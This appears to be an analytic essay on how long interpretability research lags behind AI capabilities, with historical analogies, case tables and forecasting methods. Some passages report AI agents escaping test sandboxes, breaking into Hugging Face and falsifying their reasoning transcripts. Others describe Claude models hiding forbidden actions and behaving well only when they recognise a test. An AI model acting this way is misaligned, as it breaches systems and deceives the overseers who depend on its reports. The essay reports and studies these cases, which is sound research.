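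LeCun's reply, *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that engineering has almost always come before theory, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He likened Rahimi's criticism to blaming Watt for not being Carnot. Theorists, he said, prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only when it has become useful. He also thought that insisting on theory had done harm. Researchers had neglected neural networks for more than ten years, partly because nobody could prove that training would converge, although it worked.

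Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than this suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods were important and said his main concern was teaching, because newcomers had no small, well-understood pieces to learn from. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Recht and Rahimi wrote that they wanted better experiments more than mathematical theory, and that they did not want invention to slow down.

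The steam engine came before its theory, as LeCun said, at least if "theory" means thermodynamics. But its history also supports Rahimi, because Smeaton halved the coal used per horsepower half a century before Carnot, using the kind of controlled measurement Rahimi was asking for. In some fields, success without theory is a poor guide to reliability. A computer scientist on the blog Windows on Theory (*Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, 2018) compared cryptography before its modern theory to alchemy. Many old ciphers seemed secure until someone broke them, much as KataGo seemed to judge groups of stones soundly until someone trained an opponent to exploit it.

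Rahimi and Amodei also had different complaints. Hutson's 2018 report in *Science*, *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, describes Rahimi's problem as not knowing why some algorithms work and others don't. Solving that problem requires a training explanation, whereas Amodei wants a mechanistic one.

### Cheap coal and predictable scaling

LeCun expected theorists to turn up once a technology mattered. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, gives a reason why developers might not need them. Improving a program used to take a better algorithm, and therefore some understanding. Developers can now often improve a model by adding data and computing power, and they can estimate the gain in advance from a scaling law, typically of this form:

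loss = L₀ + A / C^α

C is the computing power used in training, and researchers estimate the other values from smaller models. If α is 0.05, using ten times the computing power reduces the part of the loss above L₀ by about 11%. Finding an explanation is much less predictable, so a company that wants a better model next year has an obvious reason to add computing power instead.

Newcomen's wasteful steam engine stayed in use at coal mines long after Watt's appeared, because the mines had plenty of poor coal to burn. The Linda Hall Library has a photograph of a Newcomen engine still working in 1850.

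Nguyen adds that AI developers can train models directly towards a test score, whereas doctors cannot experiment on patients that way, and that every new generation of models gives researchers something new to explain. These points make it plausible that capabilities will advance faster than explanations of them. They don't show that scaling slowed interpretability research, which has grown a great deal during the same years. A scaling law predicts average error, which is little help in foreseeing a particular dangerous failure. Nguyen accepts this, and argues that making powerful systems pursue the aims people intend will require real understanding.

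Aspirin was reliable for 72 years without a theoretical understanding of how it worked, and Nguyen's paper acknowledges that medicine often works from incomplete accounts. The paper therefore overstates the contrast between AI and traditional sciences when it says that reliable technology in those sciences "typically emerges from theoretical understanding".

### The closest precedent

The steam engine is the most common comparison to AI but the worst match, because people designed it part by part and anyone could take it apart to see what each part did. Aspirin is closer. Its makers had a complete recipe and the drug worked reliably, but its mechanism lay in the human body, which nobody had designed.

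Anaesthesia is an even closer parallel, because its practitioners rely on measured effects, as AI developers rely on test scores. The oil rule predicted an anaesthetic's strength from how well it dissolved in oil, without identifying how the drug worked. Scaling laws similarly predict a model's loss without explaining how the model works. Researchers have since explained how some anaesthetics act on particular receptors, but not how the brain as a whole loses consciousness. AI researchers can likewise explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, but not how a reasoning model solves a hard problem.

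Explaining neural networks differs from explaining ether in two ways. Researchers can record every activation in a network, change any weight and repeat the run as often as they like, which no one can do with a patient's brain, so networks should be quicker to explain. But an explanation of a network also has to come sooner to be useful. The nervous system that ether acts on has not changed since 1846, so an explanation that takes 150 years is still worth having, whereas few people will be using today's language models even ten years from now.

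Amodei's claim is wrong if it means that people have never before relied on something they could not explain. These cases don't contradict a narrower version, that nobody had built a machine without knowing how its parts do their job. With aspirin, the unexplained part was what happened in the patient's body. Breeding is a harder case for him, because farmers reshaped maize and dogs by selection for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes, and Amodei himself likens training a model to growing a plant. But breeders began with organisms that already worked, and starting from random numbers, as training does, seems to be new.

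### Why famous cases mislead

Even for a single technology, the length of the lag depends on where the count begins, so an average of these lags is not a reliable forecast.

| Start | Explanation | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen's engine, 1712 | Carnot's limit, 1824 | 112 years |
| Watt's condenser in service, 1776 | Carnot's limit, 1824 | 48 years |
| Stone's willow extract, 1763 | Vane on prostaglandins, 1971 | 208 years |
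| Aspirin on sale, 1899 | Vane on prostaglandins, 1971 | 72 years |
| Ether, 1846 | How it removes consciousness | 180 years, open |

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. People cite aspirin because it took so long to explain, and they leave out drugs like celecoxib, whose developers knew its main target before they sold it. If nine drugs in ten had no lag and the tenth took 70 years to explain, the average lag would be seven years, but a collection of famous examples would still suggest 70.

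LeCun's list is also biased in the other direction, toward short waits. Every technology on it eventually got its theory. One that still lacked a theory would weaken the argument that engineering comes first and theory follows, so the longest waits tend to be left out. A fair estimate would have to start from a complete list, such as every drug that first went on sale in a given decade, and follow all of them, counting the wait as ongoing for any that are still unexplained.

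## What shortened the lags and what lengthened them

The AI cases are also hand-picked and too few for statistics. But individual cases can still count against a proposed cause, if an explanation came early where that cause would have made it late, or the reverse. The table compares seven cases on three conditions that might have shortened the lag.

| What needed explaining | Lag | Who had the weights | Small network | Solution to the task already known |
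|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo a prime | 1 year | Anyone could train one | Yes | Yes |
| Two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku | 58 months after GPT-3, 5 after Haiku | Anthropic | No | Yes |
| Curve detectors in InceptionV1 | 5½ years | Anyone | No | Partly |
| Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero | 6½ years after AlphaZero | Anyone | No | Partly |
| How o1 or R1 solves a hard problem | More than 2 years, open | Anyone, for R1 | No | No |
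| AlphaGo's evaluation of move 37 | More than 10½ years, open | DeepMind | No | No |
| How a DQN computes its Q-values in Pong | 13 years, open | Anyone could train one | Yes | Yes |

The first and last rows match on all three conditions, yet researchers explained much of modular addition within a year and still have not explained how a DQN plays Pong. So the three conditions together are not enough to account for the difference in lag.

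### Access to weights

If access mattered most, researchers would explain open systems before closed ones. The Go programs fit this pattern well. Outsiders could download KataGo and Leela Zero, and they discovered that KataGo has trouble with circular groups and identified some of the components Leela Zero uses to evaluate ladders. DeepMind never released AlphaGo's weights, and move 37 remains unexplained.

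DeepMind had AlphaZero's weights from the start, but its researchers did not publish what chess concepts they found in it until four years after the program appeared. Anthropic needed only five months to explain how Haiku adds, although Haiku's weights are also closed. Closed weights limit who can study a model, and the lag then depends on whether the owner has people who want to study it. Open weights don't guarantee an explanation either. R1's weights have been open for almost two years, and nobody has shown how it solves a hard problem.

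Sometimes even researchers at the company that owns a model have no access to it. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. The agents had also researched how to fake or delete their transcripts, and METR found small successful falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of those it evaluated. Neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's 51-page report contains the word "interpretability". Henry argues that the model looked unreadable because nobody had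 read it, but accepts that investigators would have struggled to analyse an episode like this with the existing tools.

Outsiders can study open models and hope that closed ones work similarly. testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the labs knows whether the recent work on readable neurons applies to the labs' unpublished designs, though at least some of it probably does.

### Small networks and known mathematics

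A small network that behaves like a large one lets researchers test far more of its parts. This sped up work on grokking, induction heads and reasoning models. For reasoning models, researchers found part of the mechanism in a small model that plays Countdown, seven months after o1. But studying a small model may not save time if the mechanism changes with size. Induction heads accounted for in-context learning in the smallest models, but mattered little for doing tasks from examples in models with more than a billion parameters.

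Other behaviours appear in small networks only if someone puts them there. In the December 2025 post that announced Google DeepMind's change of direction, Nanda, Smith and colleagues recommend doing this. Researchers can train an open model to notice when someone is testing it, or to pursue a hidden goal, and then check whether a method finds what they put in. A planted goal may be easier to find than an unintended one, so a method that passes this test may still fail on an ordinary model.

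Known mathematics helped researchers explain how a network does modular addition, because they could recognise waves and a formula taught in school in the network's activity. But researchers first have to work out which mathematics applies, and for multiplication that took more than four years. General theories of learning helped much less than knowledge of the specific task. Classical theory gave no reason to expect AlexNet to generalise, and the proof that Q-learning can diverge made DQN's success more puzzling.

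### New tools

Some explanations arrived in clusters after a new tool, as we would expect if tools were the main obstacle. For example, a single paper used attribution graphs to explain Haiku's rhymes, sums and invented calculations. Saliency maps made explanations easy to propose, but most of the published claims they inspired about game-playing agents came without a further experiment. Making explanations easier to propose doesn't shorten the lag, because the lag ends only when an explanation passes a test.

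Sparse autoencoders had a similar problem at first. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on them, hoping to turn any activity inside a model into a readable form. Nanda, Smith and colleagues write that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, they learned little about whether this was possible. They reduced the autoencoders' reconstruction error, but nobody could say how small it needed to be. They learned more from practical tests that the autoencoders could fail, such as the comparison with simple probes on unfamiliar prompts.

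Autoencoders were still good at finding things that nobody had thought to look for. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how OpenAI used them after extra training had made a model misbehave. The researchers compared the model before and after that training and picked out the features whose activity had changed most.

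The idea behind this tool was also much older than its use on language models. Barez and colleagues trace it to decades of research on sparse coding, including a 1996 paper by Olshausen and Field. That paper appeared 16 years before AlexNet, so the lack of an idea can't fully explain the wait.

### The growth of the field

According to Barez and colleagues, vision and language researchers studying networks' internals in the early years after AlexNet asked related questions, sometimes with similar techniques, but often treated them as separate lines of research. This separation probably caused some delay, since the debate about attention weights resembled the earlier one about saliency maps. Amodei names Olah as one of the first to attempt a truly systematic programme for understanding all the pieces of a network.

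Distill, an online publication, gave that programme somewhere to publish. It carried Olah's work on feature visualisation in 2017 and later the Circuits articles. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread has done the same for work on language models since 2021, and also publishes notes that would never become papers. In its October 2026 update, Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. In that update, Ayonrinde and Lindsey improved the Jacobian lens only three months after its publication, partly with a refinement that had appeared on the forum LessWrong, and released their code. Informal publication brings proposals out sooner, but it brings credible explanations sooner only if other people then test the proposals.

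Laboratories, non-profits and start-ups have since built interpretability teams. The January 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues had authors from at least a dozen organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. Counts of people and papers are rougher. *Other interpretability*, a page in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worked full time in 2025 on approaches that fit none of its other categories. Its examples include Amodei and the philosopher David Chalmers, so the estimate is not a true headcount. Anthropic's *Research* page listed 35 interpretability posts at the beginning of December 2026, compared with 50 on alignment, but neither this figure nor the estimate shows a trend.

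More researchers should mean shorter lags, and the lags of a few months all date from recent years. But the teams at the laboratories brought people, tools and access at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of these shortened the lags. Even though the field was larger than ever when reasoning models appeared, how they solve hard problems is still an open question.

A long lag can reflect neglect as well as difficulty. A small, old Pong network still has no mechanistic explanation, most likely because many researchers moved on to language models.

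### Whether anyone needed the explanation

Developers have a strong reason to explain a system if they can't improve it otherwise. Zeiler and Fergus, for example, made pictures of a network's features that helped them build a more accurate one. Once developers could rely on scaling instead, they had less reason to look inside. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by Chris Potts of Stanford, describes sceptics who consider analysis overrated because they see AI as an engineering discipline guided by concrete results. Potts is more optimistic, and argues that a deterministic system built by people should be much easier to understand than a living one.

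KataGo does not fit this cause well. Its developers needed to fix how it handled circular groups, and they had the weights and a reliable way to trigger the mistake. Four years later, still nobody had tested an explanation of why the network makes the mistake.

Safety concerns have recently made the need for explanations more urgent. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire while staff were trying to understand the breaches of summer 2026. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The possible price of more than $5 billion for Goodfire suggests that money for this research is no longer scarce, at least for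 some start-ups.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic change their aims

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that over the previous year it had moved from full reverse-engineering, which means working out everything a network computes, to "pragmatic" interpretability. One reason Nanda, Smith and colleagues gave was that they and others had made less progress than they had hoped. Most techniques struggled with large models that use tools and reason at length. Removing part of a network gave unclear results, because other parts often compensated.

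The team also wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially within two to five in case very powerful AI arrived that soon. The team now starts with a concrete problem, picks a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

Nanda (2025), in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, used an example from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers derived a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activity:

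steered activity = activity − k · (direction for "this is a test")

Here k sets the strength of the change. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did not provide a better direction, despite the years of work that had gone into them. The intervention came before the model's public release, so it had no lag under the dating rule. But it explains very little, because it lets researchers reduce the model's awareness of tests without showing how the model recognises one. Researchers also have to check that the extra misbehaviour isn't a side effect of disturbing the model, a difficulty the DeepMind team itself points out.

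Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift a year later. Its main aim had been to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components, but it now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

Lindsey's reasons concern demand more than disappointment. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading a model's text may reveal less in future. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" when they did so. The team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

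### The case for full reverse-engineering

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, defends the older aim. It argues that a mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to find out what a model is actually doing, and that the circuits researchers find are becoming simpler and more faithful. Its examples include OpenAI's work on circuit sparsity, which trains networks with most weights set to zero, leaving fewer connections to explain. DeepMind's team sees no sign that such methods will become efficient enough to use on the leading models.

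People also disagree about how science advances. A commenter on the post by Nanda, Smith and colleagues argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be good for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. Both claims can be true, so the field has reason to do some open-ended research and some incremental work.

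*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a more specific objection. Interpretability methods take more resources than testing a model's behaviour, so if researchers judge both by the same score, they will keep the methods that score well, whether or not those methods produce understanding. Nanda, Smith and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, warning that a lie detector could get a perfect test score by catching only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". They also count predicting an intervention's effect as a suitable task, and a credible explanation has to pass that kind of test anyway.

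Rare failures may need the ambitious approach. If a model fails catastrophically on one task in a million, 10,000 test tasks have a 99 per cent chance of showing no failure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes an alternative that the Alignment Research Center hopes to develop. Researchers would detect structure as training adds it to a model, use that structure to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without having to observe one, and train the model to lower the estimate. This remains a plan and depends on mathematics that the organisation is still developing.

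The change of aims at the two companies will probably bring faster partial explanations of specific behaviours, especially dangerous ones in current models. These explanations may also be better tested, because both teams now want results that someone can use. Complete mechanistic explanations are likely to take longer than they would have under the old aims, assuming those aims were achievable. Older open cases such as AlphaGo are even less likely to get attention.

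### Research by AI agents

AI agents already do some of this work. DeepMind's team reports that it can hand them certain systematic investigations. At Goodfire, agents wrote the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues evaluated with their substitution test.

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, automated a different job, the search for circuits in GPT-2 small. Researchers usually remove some of the roughly 32,000 connections between the model's parts and check whether a behaviour survives. Existing programs can do this, but start again for each behaviour. Khadka used reinforcement learning to train a single agent on 12 behaviours. The agent starts from the 3,000 connections that another method ranks highest and makes a series of cuts. It earns rewards for keeping the circuit small and its faithfulness above a target:

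faithfulness = 1 − (change in predictions with this circuit alone) / (change with every connection cut)

The agent then searched for circuits behind seven behaviours that it had not met in training:

| New behaviour | Connections kept | Known heads included | Connections kept after brief extra training | Faithfulness after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 628 | 7 of 7 | 390 | 0.995 |
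| Matching a verb to its subject | 480 | 11 of 12 | 440 | 0.937 |
| Completing an acronym | 491 | 7 of 8 | 445 | 0.957 |
| Simple syllogism | 1,175 | 5 of 5 | 290 | 0.920 |
| Syllogism with opposites | 779 | 9 of 9 | 700 | 0.943 |
| Naming a country's capital | 753 | None published | 650 | 0.892 |
| Multiple choice | 819 | 3 of 3 | 700 | 0.933 |

Removing these circuits from the model destroyed the behaviours, and random sets of connections of the same size could not reproduce them. This is good evidence that the agent learned something general about searching GPT-2 small. The circuits also include the known heads, but this is weaker evidence because several hundred connections can involve many of the model's 144 heads. The faithfulness score relies on activations from other prompts, and Geng and colleagues found that such scores sometimes favour the worse of two circuits.

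Khadka acknowledges that separate searches still find smaller circuits at lower cost. The agent also leaves people to work out what the heads in each circuit compute.

The agent was trained and tested on GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. Its skill carries over to new behaviours, but nobody has shown this for new models. This matters because agents speed up AI development as well as the study of AI, so researchers may have less time with each model before its successor arrives.

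Some design changes make models easier to explain. Cammarata reports that changes meant to help deep layers learn also unintentionally made InceptionV1's last layer readable. But when models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, their text reveals less about how they work. Methods that researchers can refit to each new model with little work are the most likely to keep up. The Jacobian lens is one such method, while researchers who trace circuits by hand have to start again with each model.

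## Whether the lag is shrinking or growing, and whether it can be forecast

Since 2012, the wait for a mechanistic explanation of some part of a new system has fallen from more than seven years to seven months. No milestone system has been mechanistically explained as a whole except, arguably, a one-layer network that does arithmetic. The table lists the cases behind both statements. A plus sign marks a case that has no explanation yet, with the months counted up to December 2026.

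| Milestone | Kind of explanation | First credible explanation | Tested on | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, October 2012 | Behavioural | November 2013, image regions that matter | A close copy | 13 |
| | Representational | April 2017, concepts that units match | AlexNet | 54 |
| | Mechanistic, one part | March 2020, curve detectors | InceptionV1 | 89 |
| | Mechanistic, whole | None | | 170+ |
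| DQN, December 2013 | Behavioural | May 2025, dependence on the opponent in Pong | DQN | 137 |
| | Mechanistic, one part or whole | None | | 156+ |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | Behavioural | 2022–23, misjudged circular groups | KataGo | 80–82 |
| | Mechanistic, one part | March 2023, ladder components | Leela Zero | 84 |
| | Mechanistic, whole | None | | 129+ |
| AlphaZero, December 2017 | Representational | November 2021, human chess concepts | AlphaZero | 47 |
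| | Mechanistic, one part | June 2024, look-ahead | Leela Chess Zero | 78 |
| | Mechanistic, whole | None | | 108+ |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Mechanistic, one part | October 2023, function vectors | Other language models | 41 |
| | Representational | November 2026, what neurons respond to | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 78 |
| | Mechanistic, whole | None | | 79+ |
| Grokking, January 2022 | Mechanistic, one part | January 2023, addition using waves | The same kind of network | 12 |
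| o1, September 2024 | Mechanistic, one part | April 2025, checking Countdown answers | A small model | 7 |
| | Mechanistic, whole | None | | 27+ |
| Unique Games proof, October 2026 | Mechanistic, one part or whole | None | | 2+ |

The table has no rows for training explanations because nobody has completed one. AlexNet has gone 170 months without one, and DQN 156. Of the six partial mechanisms, only the one for grokking was found in the kind of network that reached the milestone, while the other five were found in related systems.

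### Why the finished cases mislead

Suppose half of all lags last one year and half last five, and this never changes. By the end of 2026, every milestone from 2012 has an explanation, and the average lag is three years. Among the milestones from 2024, only the half with one-year lags have an explanation, so the average is one year. The lag appears to have fallen by two-thirds, though the actual lags are no shorter. Counting the unexplained milestones at their current two years raises the 2024 average to a year and a half, still only half the true average.

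Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. The usual remedy, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, counts an open case for as long as anyone has followed it and then drops it:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), over every lag tᵢ up to t

S(t) is the estimated share of milestones still unexplained after t months. For each lag tᵢ, dᵢ is the number of milestones explained at that lag, and nᵢ is the number that had waited that long without an explanation. If the invented example has ten milestones each from 2012 and 2024, five in each group are explained after one year. S is therefore 1 − 5/10, or 50 per cent, for both years, and the false trend disappears.

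Eight milestones in the table can have a partial mechanism. The Unique Games proof drops out after two months, which leaves seven.

| Lag in months | Milestone explained | Waiting just before | Still unexplained, S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | o1 | 7 | 86% |
| 12 | Grokking | 6 | 71% |
| 41 | GPT-3 | 5 | 57% |
| 78 | AlphaZero | 4 | 43% |
| 84 | AlphaGo | 3 | 29% |
| 89 | AlexNet | 2 | 14% |

The share falls below half at 78 months. The six finished cases alone have a median of about 60 months and a mean of 52, so ignoring DQN makes the wait look much shorter. But with only seven cases, the usual 95 per cent interval around the figure of 43 per cent runs from about 6 to 80 per cent.

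The result also depends on choices that no formula can make:

| Change | Milestones with a partial mechanism | Months until half have one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 8 | 78 |
| Count GPT-3's wait from the transformer in 2017 | 6 of 8 | 78 |
| Replace AlexNet with InceptionV1 (2014) | 6 of 8 | 66 |
| Reject the ladder components and the Countdown heads | 4 of 8 | 89 |
| Accept only tests on the milestone's own kind of network | 1 of 8 | Not reached |

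The rule in the fourth row is reasonable, because the ladder study found components without fully explaining the steps, and checking a Countdown answer is a small part of what o1 does. Under this rule o1 counts as unexplained again, so it is treated as waiting for 27 months and then drops out, and only five milestones are left at 41 months. Moving the start dates changes the result by a year at most, but the strictest test removes nearly every existing explanation.

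### Shorter waits for smaller parts

The Kaplan–Meier estimate pools old and new milestones, which could hide a real trend. Among milestones with a partial mechanism, the wait for one got shorter with each milestone after DQN: 84, 78, 41, 12 and 7 months. If the seven waits, excluding the Unique Games proof, were in random order, the three newest milestones would have the three shortest waits one time in 35. The cases were hand-picked, so these odds mean less than they would for a random sample, but the pattern is hard to dismiss.

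The decline in the lag may reflect when the explanations were published more than anything about the systems. All six partial mechanisms appeared within about five years, between March 2020 and April 2025, while the milestones they explain span twelve. When explanations bunch together like this, later milestones are bound to have shorter lags. AlexNet's lag was more than seven years partly because almost nobody was tracing circuits for most of that time. That delay is over, and its end could shorten the lag only once, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate the decline.

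The time until researchers first explain part of how a system works can also shrink while they understand a smaller share of each system. A language model has far more behaviours than an image classifier, and more researchers are studying them. Somebody will probably find one that is easy to trace, such as adding two-digit numbers, even if most of the others remain unexplained.

Whole systems provide no evidence that the lag is shrinking or growing. AlexNet has gone without a full explanation for longer than o1 only because it is older, and both still lack one.

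### The lag measured in capability

A lag of two years matters more if models change a great deal in that time. One way to measure the change is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at the evaluation organisation METR defined as the length of task a model completes half the time. They measured length by how long the task takes people with relevant expertise. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, its growth during a lag is:

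growth = 2^(lag / doubling time)

METR first estimated that task length doubles about every 7 months. At that rate, it grows about 11-fold (2^(24/7)) during a 24-month lag. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months, which means about 100-fold growth over the same 24 months. For task length to grow only 11-fold during the lag, the lag would have to shrink to about a year.

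By this measure, a lag can shrink in months but still span the same growth in capability. GPT-3's lag of 41 months at the old rate and a lag of 21 months at the new rate both span roughly 58-fold growth in the horizon. In March 2025, when Anthropic published its account of how Haiku adds, the best public models had a horizon of about an hour. By November 2026, according to Kinniment and colleagues, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

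The doubling time depends on the period and the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Growth during a 24-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Original trend, 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months | 11-fold |
| Models since 2023, old tasks | 165 days | 21-fold |
| Models since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 48-fold |
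| November 2026 report | 3.6 months | 100-fold |
| Models since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 300-fold |

Two rows cover the same period and mostly the same models, but changing the tasks more than doubled the growth. Because the formula is exponential, a modest disagreement about the doubling time becomes a large one about the size of the lag.

The horizons of individual models are even less certain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, and estimated the rest. METR (2026) wrote in a March note on its modelling assumptions that the limited range of tasks often leaves horizons uncertain by a factor of two either way. The trend seems more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for the uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent. A systematic error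 in the human times could still shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR estimates a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so models passed through most of the 2-to-30-minute range between those two releases. This may explain some of the fast growth measured since 2023, but not the growth in 2026, which took place well beyond 30 minutes.

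Naam (2026) objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. He compared benchmark estimates of horizons at 80 per cent success with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside the companies. The benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. If he is right, useful work grows less than 100-fold over a 24-month lag. However, he made his estimates by converting scores from a general capability index into METR horizons, so part of the gap may come from the conversion.

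None of this applies to AlexNet, DQN and AlphaGo, because METR's trend starts with GPT-2 in 2019 and nobody has a comparable scale for older systems.

### Amodei's race

Amodei wrote in 2025 that interpretability and model intelligence were in a race. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability could reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or by 2030 to 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, which could be years before its problems can be reliably diagnosed.

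Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed two ways to close the gap between interpretability and capabilities. He wanted companies and universities to put more people on interpretability, and he argued that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use to understand their models. Anthropic's own goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, several years before the date Amodei was willing to bet on.

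The case for optimism was the speed of recent work. A year earlier, Amodei noted, nobody could trace a model's thoughts or identify millions of concepts inside it. Anthropic had also run an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But the company had found just over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, and Amodei believed that even a small one might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3 per cent of the concepts in the medium-sized model. If Cammarata is right that neurons were readable all along, the count of features matters less.

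A tool could meet the 2027 goal without closing any mechanistic case in the table, because detecting a fault is much easier than explaining how the system works. With a year left, it is also hard to tell whether Anthropic is on track, since nobody has defined "problem" or "most".

Potts's answer to sceptics, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, is more cautious about safety, where he had no success story to cite in August 2025. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, no study of the model's internals played a part. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on large-scale adversarial testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

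Potts expected behavioural tests to break down eventually, and they began to almost immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved only after Anthropic had suppressed its awareness of being tested. This case is closer to the success story he was missing.

Potts has better evidence that interpretability is useful at all. Besides Zeiler and Fergus's improved image classifier, he credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers. He also warns against dismissing any field, because he watched neural networks go from being mocked as a dead end to being central to AI. This is a fair reason to keep funding the research, but such comebacks are easier to remember than the fields that stayed dead ends.

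### Arguments that the lag will never end

Some people think explanations will never fully catch up with capabilities. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues this by contradiction. If someone could fully explain a language model, with readable rules that describe what it does with every input, those rules would amount to an expert system. Expert systems dominated AI in the 1980s, and people built them by writing specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. They are much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that the rules can't cover everything the model does, and that whatever they leave out is what makes the model valuable.

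The comparison with expert systems is the weak step in the argument. Those programs contained the rules that people managed to write after interviewing specialists. Their failure shows that this way of finding rules doesn't work well, but it doesn't show that no adequate rules exist. Rules extracted from a trained network might be far more numerous and unlike anything a specialist would say in an interview.

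Cheng argues that the obstacle is more fundamental, because discrete language can't capture quantities that all depend on one another continuously, however long the manual. The example is Cook Ding, who in an old Chinese story carves an ox with perfect skill but can't fully explain how. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he used, which depends on the angle of his wrist. But engineers routinely describe such quantities with differential equations, and Cheng's own account relies on them. The handwritten curve detectors were also a readable description of a continuous calculation.

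Cheng argues that Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a model from explaining itself. The theorem concerns statements that a consistent formal system can express but not prove. It does not prevent a system from containing a description of itself, and a computer program can print its own complete code. Cheng also argues that using a larger model to explain a smaller one only moves the problem, because someone must then explain the larger model. This would be true if people had to trust the explanation, but they can test it, as researchers did when they replaced neurons' activity with activity predicted from descriptions written by AI agents.

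A better argument comes from a result that Cheng cites as the Complexity Gap Theorem, which holds that any explanation much simpler than the model must be wrong for some inputs. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces a model's answers is a billion bits long. A million-bit explanation that gave the right answer for every input would be a shorter program that does the same thing, which contradicts the assumption.

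The theorem rules out a short and perfect explanation of such a model. It doesn't establish how many inputs a short explanation would get wrong, or whether those inputs matter. A trained network may also be much more compressible than its number of weights suggests, as the work on generalisation showed for some image classifiers. But if "whole" meant every input, the theorem is a reason the last column of any table like the one above could stay open permanently.

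According to Cheng, Stephen Wolfram reaches a similar conclusion from computational irreducibility. The only way to find the result of an irreducible process is to run every step, so a model restricted to understandable processes would lose the power of irreducible ones. But people can often predict a system's broad behaviour without following its steps, as when they calculate the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules.

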